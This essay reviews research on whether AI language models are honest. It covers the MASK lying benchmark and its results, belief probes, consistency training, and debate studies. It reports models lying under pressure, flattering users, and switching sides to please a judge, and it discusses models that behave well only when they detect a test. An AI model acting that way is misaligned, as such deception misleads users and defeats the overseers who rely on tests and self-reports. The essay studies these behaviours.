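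Models' flattering answers about themselves are the most suspect evidence, because we would expect the same answers from a model trained to make a good impression. In a test of whether models misuse tools under pressure, the models almost always said they would not, but their answers about AI agents in general were more informative. They evidently had some information about which situations lead AI agents to misbehave, but didn't apply it to themselves. People often do the same thing sincerely. For example, a driver may know that most accidents happen close to home and still feel safe driving to the shops.

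Blandfort and Pawar looked for hidden self-knowledge with a list experiment, a survey method in which someone says how many statements on a list are true without admitting to any particular one. This might have revealed knowledge the models were concealing, but it didn't help where direct questions had failed. Blandfort and Pawar say they still can't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting. To do that, researchers would need evidence of what a model took to be true when it answered, and a mismatch between its answer and its later behavior doesn't provide that evidence.

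## Can consistency between words and actions show that an AI system is honest?

To test whether a model is honest, a researcher needs a measure of its beliefs that is independent of the statement being tested. This is easiest to get for plain facts, because the researcher can ask about a fact in an ordinary conversation and then see whether the model gives a different answer when it has a reason to.

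### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a large test on this plan. They keep to the usual definition of lying, which includes an intention to deceive. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

The researchers first give the model a pressure prompt, which provides a reason to say something false without telling the model to lie. For the poverty example, the prompt might make the model the spokesman for a politician who boasts of having nearly abolished poverty. They then ask about the same claim three times in neutral terms. If the claim has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions to check that the model's answers are consistent. Another language model identifies the position in each reply, and a program compares the positions.

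If the neutral answers conflict, or the model doesn't know, the researchers record that it has no belief and so can't have lied. The model has lied only if, under pressure, it clearly contradicts a steady neutral answer. Dodging the question doesn't count. The researchers score accuracy separately, by whether the neutral answer is true. A model that says in both settings that the poverty rate was 4% is inaccurate but honest.

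The researchers tested about 30 models, all from early 2025 or before, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. These are six of them:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no steady belief | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 71.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
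| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was openly honest more often than any other model, but still in fewer than half of the cases. The official honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, and Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that knew very little, scored highest on it. It seldom lied because it seldom had both a steady belief and a clear answer. Comparing models therefore requires looking at the first two columns together.

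Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). Small models' lack of beliefs explains part of the negative correlation. When Ren and colleagues excluded cases where a model had no belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative.

They also ran each pressure prompt ten times on most of the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42.1% of the examples. If it had had the same 26.6% chance of lying on every run of every example, that figure would have been about 95%. So its lies were concentrated on particular prompts, as they would be if certain situations reliably led it to lie.

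To test whether GPT-4o knew that its pressured answers were false, the researchers asked it a follow-up question meant to take it out of its role. In the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest, its admissions and denials matched the researchers' labels 83.6% of the time. This makes it unlikely that most of the contradictions were scoring errors. It is weaker evidence about whether GPT-4o knew an answer was false when it gave it, because the model could have noticed the mistake only when asked the follow-up question.

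The intention to mislead is harder to establish. Ren and colleagues built it into the scenarios rather than testing for it. Some scenarios have the model deceive the person it is talking to, while in others a user asks for text, such as a press statement, that would deceive somebody else. A model that writes such a statement is helping with a deception, which may be a serious fault, but its role is closer to a ghostwriter's than a liar's. The benchmark also ignores lies of omission, so a model that misled people using only true statements, like Williams's woman who opened your mail, would not lose points.

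A contradiction in MASK is still fairly good evidence of dishonesty, at least when the model is speaking to its own user, but agreement is much weaker evidence of honesty. If a developer trained a model to say that a harmful product is safe, and the model said so with or without pressure, MASK would classify the model as honest but mistaken, even if it had the correct information and used it elsewhere.

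### Conditions for attributing a belief

This assumes that the neutral answer is what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone. Bets are little help, because a model can't collect its winnings and may not want them. They add that models do little except produce text. That argument is weaker now that models carry out long tasks as agents, but a model still has no obvious stake in a bet.

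One proposal is to look inside the model for a representation of truth, a pattern that marks a sentence as true or false and then affects what the model writes. Researchers often search for one with a probe, a small separate program that uses only the model's internal activity to predict whether the model treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling what the probe finds a belief, and a model can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

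The first is accuracy. On simple questions the model should be able to answer, the representation should mostly be right, since true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success. But a probe can pass this test by detecting something other than belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

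Coherence requires the representation to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Coherence isn't enough either, because other properties are just as coherent as truth. For example, a probe might be detecting what most Westerners believe.

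Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation works across subjects, such as cities, numbers and people. Without it, researchers could learn nothing about a model's views on a job applicant from a probe they had checked on geography. The evidence for uniformity was discouraging when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote, because Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found that a model could represent truth differently even for positive and negative statements about cities.

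The last condition is that the model uses the representation to produce its answers. Researchers can test this by altering the representation so that a true sentence registers as false, then checking whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way. For example, if "umbrellas keep people dry" no longer registers as true, the model might recommend taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella.

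Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a deceptive model would also do better with more true beliefs. A good liar has to know the truth to avoid it. A belief can therefore guide a lie as much as an honest answer, so researchers who looked only for a representation that matched the model's output would miss the cases that matter, in which the model is lying.

MASK's repeated questions test coherence only narrowly, and larger models passed its consistency checks more often. MASK doesn't test whether a model uses the same belief in its other work. Capable models have been found to make many different decisions as if they were relying on a single degree of belief. This partly fills the gap, but the finding comes from different models and tasks than MASK's.

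The neutral question and the pressured one also come in separate conversations, and the pressured prompt may itself change what a model believes. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding prompts with phrases like "new evidence suggests". A reliable probe could do better by reading the model's belief while the model gives the suspect answer.

### Training models to match their self-descriptions

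If a model's words and conduct don't match, a developer might train it until they do. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for this kind of training but report no experiments of their own. They observe that developers usually train a model on one response at a time, and so can miss faults that appear only when several responses are compared. For example, a model that praises a poem when the user says she wrote it, and criticizes it when she says she didn't, might sound reasonable both times.

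Their remedy is to score a set of responses together, giving 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not, and train the model to raise its average score. They extend the idea to a model's descriptions of itself. The model claims to have a trait, then acts in several situations, and a judge decides whether its actions match the claim. Suppose a model claims that it never abandons a correct answer when a user objects, but does so in 40 of 100 conversations. If each conversation were scored in the same way, the model would average −0.4.

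The model could reach a perfect 0 either by learning to say that it gives in about 40% of the time or by never giving in. Pres and colleagues treat these as different aims, calling the second self-alignment and the first faithful self-description. Like the wide-scope norm, the score doesn't specify whether to change the description or the conduct, so a developer has to decide. In some forms of the training, she can hold either one fixed and adjust the other.

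Correcting the model's description of itself is enough for honesty. A model that admits it gives in 40% of the time is a poor adviser, but users know to press it for reasons. If its behavior is changed instead, users get a better adviser, and its original claim that it never gives in becomes true. But that doesn't show that the model was sincere when it first made the claim, or that it has learned to describe itself accurately. If later training made it give in more often, it might still claim that it never does.

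A model could also score well on consistency in undesirable ways, by describing itself so vaguely that any behavior would fit or by becoming so cautious that it never did anything to contradict itself. Pres and colleagues anticipate the problem of excessive caution and suggest also rewarding the model for being helpful and specific. They cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models that already flattered users do so more.

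The hardest case is a model that acts out a false account of itself. It says that it never gives in to pressure, but it stands firm only when it recognises a test. It therefore gets a perfect score for consistency even though its account is false. Pres and colleagues concede that consistent behaviour and explanations do not by themselves guarantee honesty. They also consider the possibility that a model trained to be consistent everywhere may form a stable picture of itself and its situation, which would make it better at noticing tests.

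They think the training will still help overseers on balance, because a model used to describing itself accurately might just report that it means to deceive, and because a false story becomes harder to keep up as the number and variety of checks increases. The second reason depends on the checks reaching the situations where the model behaves differently. If the model departs from its story in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing every departure. A 95% chance of catching at least one would require a sample of about 30,000.

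### Evidence that would separate the cases

A developer can tell whether training corrected a model's description of its behavior or changed the behavior itself by measuring both before and after. Suppose a model's stated rate of giving in is zero, but its actual rate is 40%. If the stated rate rises to 40% after training and the actual rate stays the same, the training corrected the description. If the actual rate falls to zero and the stated rate stays the same, the training changed the behavior. The tests should use situations unlike those in the training, since the model may have learned only how to behave in familiar ones.

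To detect whether a model is putting on an act during tests, researchers need conversations that it has no reason to think are tests, such as a sample of its real use. If a model says it stands firm, but does so in 99% of tests and only 60% of real conversations, its description of itself is false in real use, where it matters. This difference wouldn't prove deceit, because models' behaviour varies a good deal between similar situations and they predict it badly, so the model may not have noticed the difference. Researchers would learn more by changing a single detail that suggests a test, such as an obviously invented company name, and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

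The most direct evidence of insincerity would come from inside the model. Suppose researchers had a probe that met Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions on ordinary facts and also worked on statements about the model whose truth was already known. They could read the probe while the model said "I never give in to pressure". If the probe classified the statement as false, that would be strong evidence of a lie. If it classified the statement as true, the model would be sincere but mistaken. If it classified the statement as neither, the model would probably have no view on the matter and be repeating what AI assistants usually say. The developer should keep such a probe out of training, because a model rewarded for satisfying it might learn to do so without becoming more honest.

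The evidence Herrmann and Levinstein review does not yet justify that much trust in any probe. Simpler measures can still be informative. Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and calculated how strongly each model preferred the honest ones. Models with a stronger preference for honesty tended to lie less often under pressure, with a correlation of about −0.5. A model's hypothetical choices therefore give some indication of how honest it is compared with other models, but not enough to show that any particular model is honest.

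### Arguing against one's own position

A model that says something it doesn't believe isn't always being dishonest. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that this claim is about what the debaters believe, whereas earlier experiments had looked only at whether they were defending the correct answer.

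In one study, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered 300 moral and other contentious questions five times, and the researchers took a model's most frequent answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. Before some debates, a model read a description of the judge suggesting that he would disagree with it, and could then choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge.

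Carro and colleagues call this sycophantic, but the models had been instructed to win. A barrister who picked the easier side to argue wouldn't be lying about her opinions. It would be more worrying if a model did the same when a user asked for its honest view.

In the debates, each model argued both for and against its prior belief. Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed here to be objective, was the judge. All four models won more often when they defended their stated beliefs. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model on the same question, it more often rated those against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

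Carro and colleagues take the first result to support the idea that lying convincingly is hard, but there is a simpler explanation. Many of the questions had an obvious answer, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, so a model arguing against its belief was often defending the worse side. Claude 3.5 Haiku also reached the same verdict on a question whoever was arguing in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, depending on the format, which suggests that it had views of its own. If it shared the debaters' views, they would win more often on their own side even if believing a claim did not help them argue for it.

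A better test would use questions on which two debaters disagree. They would argue for what they believe in one debate and swap sides in a second. If a position did better when its defender believed it, belief would be affecting the result. The judges should also be human. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human judges and that their measure of belief is weak.

### What developers ask of their models

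Developers' rules mostly treat a debate like this as harmless. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions, and says that arguing a side, persuasive writing and role-play the user has set up are not lies. It also says Claude should not express more or less confidence than it has. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, similarly tells them to express uncertainty where it is warranted. It also tells them not to mislead users by saying something false or by deliberately omitting something that would change a user's understanding of the matter. This standard is broader than MASK's, which does not cover omissions.

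These rules are about sincerity, so a model could follow all of them and still fail to act on its stated confidence, as the models in RiskEval often did.

Anthropic's constitution includes, among the behaviours that help people oversee AI, that Claude should behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or observing it, and should be open about how it expects to behave. The first requirement compares actions only with other actions, so a model that was equally rude in both settings would satisfy it. The second connects words with actions, but a model can sincerely describe how it expects to behave and still be wrong. Together they rule out a model that stands firm only in tests, because it would have to either change how it behaves when unobserved or warn people about the difference.
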